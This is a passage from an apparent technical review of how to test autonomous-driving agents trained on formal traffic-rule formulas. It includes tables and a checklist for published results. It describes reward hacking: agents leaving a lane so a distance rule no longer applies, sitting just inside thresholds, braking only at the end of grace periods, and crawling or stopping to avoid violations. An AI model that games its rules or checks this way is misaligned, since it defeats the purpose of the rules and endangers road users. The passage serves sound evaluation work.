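A search for violations can't find bad driving that the formula permits. An agent that trains on a formula may discover such driving, often by making the "if" part false so that the rule no longer applies. After training, testers should compare how often each rule applied to the trained agent and to an untrained or rule-based agent in the same scenarios. If the safe-distance rule applied half as often to the trained agent, it may have learned to avoid triggering the rule instead of obeying it.

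| Behaviour | Sign in the traces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lane so that "in the same lane" becomes false | Lane changes just before the distance rule would fail; small gaps to vehicles in the next lane | Deduced from R_G1 |
| Stays just inside a threshold | Many values close to the threshold | Deduced from the parameters |
| Uses the whole grace period after every cut-in | No braking for almost three seconds, then hard braking | Deduced from R_G1 |
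| Stands still or crawls | Few violations and little progress | Known problem in reward design; a shift towards braking observed |

An agent can avoid violating R_G1 by leaving its lane, because the rule applies only to vehicles that share a lane. An agent that is too close to a lorry can move over and drive diagonally behind it, where the rule requires no distance. The 2025 junction agent of Abouelazm and co-authors did something similar, leaving the road in dense traffic only when it was penalised for being close to other cars. A tester can measure the distance to the nearest vehicle in any lane, which doesn't depend on the same-lane predicate.

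Values close to a threshold are suspicious if the developer chose the threshold, but harmless if the law sets it, as with a speed limit. Moving the threshold slightly and checking compliance again tests for this. For example, raising the reaction time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds increases the required gap at 108 km/h from 11.1 to 14.1 metres. If compliance then drops sharply, the agent was keeping to the developer's chosen value.

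The grace period gives a driver time to open the gap gently, but the formula lets the agent do nothing until the last moment. The rule against unnecessary braking doesn't discourage this, since it permits hard braking once the distance is too short. In traffic where a vehicle cuts in every four seconds, the agent would have to keep a safe distance from the latest one only a quarter of the time.

A stationary car obeys most traffic rules. Two of the motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues should keep cars from stopping or driving too slowly without reason, but both have gaps. The rule on traffic flow does not apply when there is a slow vehicle anywhere ahead in the same lane within sensor range. On a road without a speed limit, a car travelling at 75 km/h counts as slow, so the ego vehicle may drive at 10 km/h behind it. The rule against stopping allows an exception when a vehicle is standing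 ahead, again at any distance, so the ego vehicle may stop 150 metres behind a broken-down vehicle.

The best evidence of such a tendency comes from the agent that Dagda and colleagues trained on three Highway Code checks. With the learning algorithm that scored best on the rules, the agent braked in 38.7 percent of cases when driving straight and accelerated in 4 percent. With the other two algorithms, it braked in about 30 percent and accelerated in about 10 percent. They see this as safer driving, and it may be, but the reward had no term for reaching a destination and the test used recorded images, so we can't tell whether the car would have arrived.

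Standing still can also be dangerous or illegal. Jian and colleagues mention a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside a junction and caused long queues, though they don't link the stop to any rule in its training.

### Evaluators that share the agent's mistakes

Dagda's experiment used the same rule checks for the reward and the final score, which is convenient but hides any error in the checks. For example, the distance check counts only the worst of the current conditions. If rain and poor visibility each require 1.5 times the normal distance, the check still requires only 1.5 times when both occur. An agent that learns to keep this distance gets full marks in the test, even if the two conditions together require 2.25 times the normal distance.

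The remedy is to test agents on a held-out formula, which is a second version of the same law, preferably written by other people, that nobody uses in training or tuning. For R_G1, it could use the distance at which German fines begin. Agents will usually score worse on the held-out formula, and the size of the drop shows how much they learned about the training formula instead of the rule.

A related fault is to trust predicates that come from a fallible vision model. Dagda and colleagues don't report how accurate theirs is. When the model misses a pedestrian, the image is left out of the count, which can inflate the reported compliance. Suppose 1,000 images show a pedestrian with priority and the model detects the pedestrian in 900 of them. If the agent slows down in those 900 and drives on in the other 100, the reported compliance is 100 percent, but the true figure is 90 percent. This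 is quite likely, because an agent trained on these labels wasn't trained to slow down for the pedestrians that the vision model missed.

The simulator in this experiment knows where every pedestrian is, so the researchers could have measured the error directly. This is harder on the road, where a monitor that relies on the vehicle's own perception will miss the same signs and people as the vehicle. Ordinary measurement errors matter too. Wan and colleagues point out that a position error of 10 centimetres is more than half the width of a lane line, so a monitor can easily be wrong about whether a tyre has crossed the line's centre. A well-designed monitor would report such cases as undecided.

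Finally, testers have to let the agent drive in a closed-loop test, where each action changes what the agent sees next and small mistakes can build up. If an agent brakes slightly too late when tested on recorded images, each new image still comes from the recorded driver's safe position. In a simulator, the agent would continue from its own worse position. Testers should also say which part of each drive they scored. Wan and colleagues usually skip the first three seconds while the controller settles, which is a large part of a ten-second scenario.

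### A checklist for published results

- **Applicability:** for each rule, the number of separate situations in which it applied, for the trained agent and for a baseline on the same scenarios.
- **Violations:** for each rule, how often the agent broke it, how badly and for how long, with collisions listed separately from comfort.
- **Progress:** the share of drives completed and the average speed, next to the violations.
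- **Held-out formulas:** compliance with at least one version of each important rule that played no part in training, and the measured accuracy of any predicates taken from images.
- **Closed-loop results:** complete drives in which the agent controls the vehicle, including scenarios found by a search for failures, with the number of attempts the search needed.
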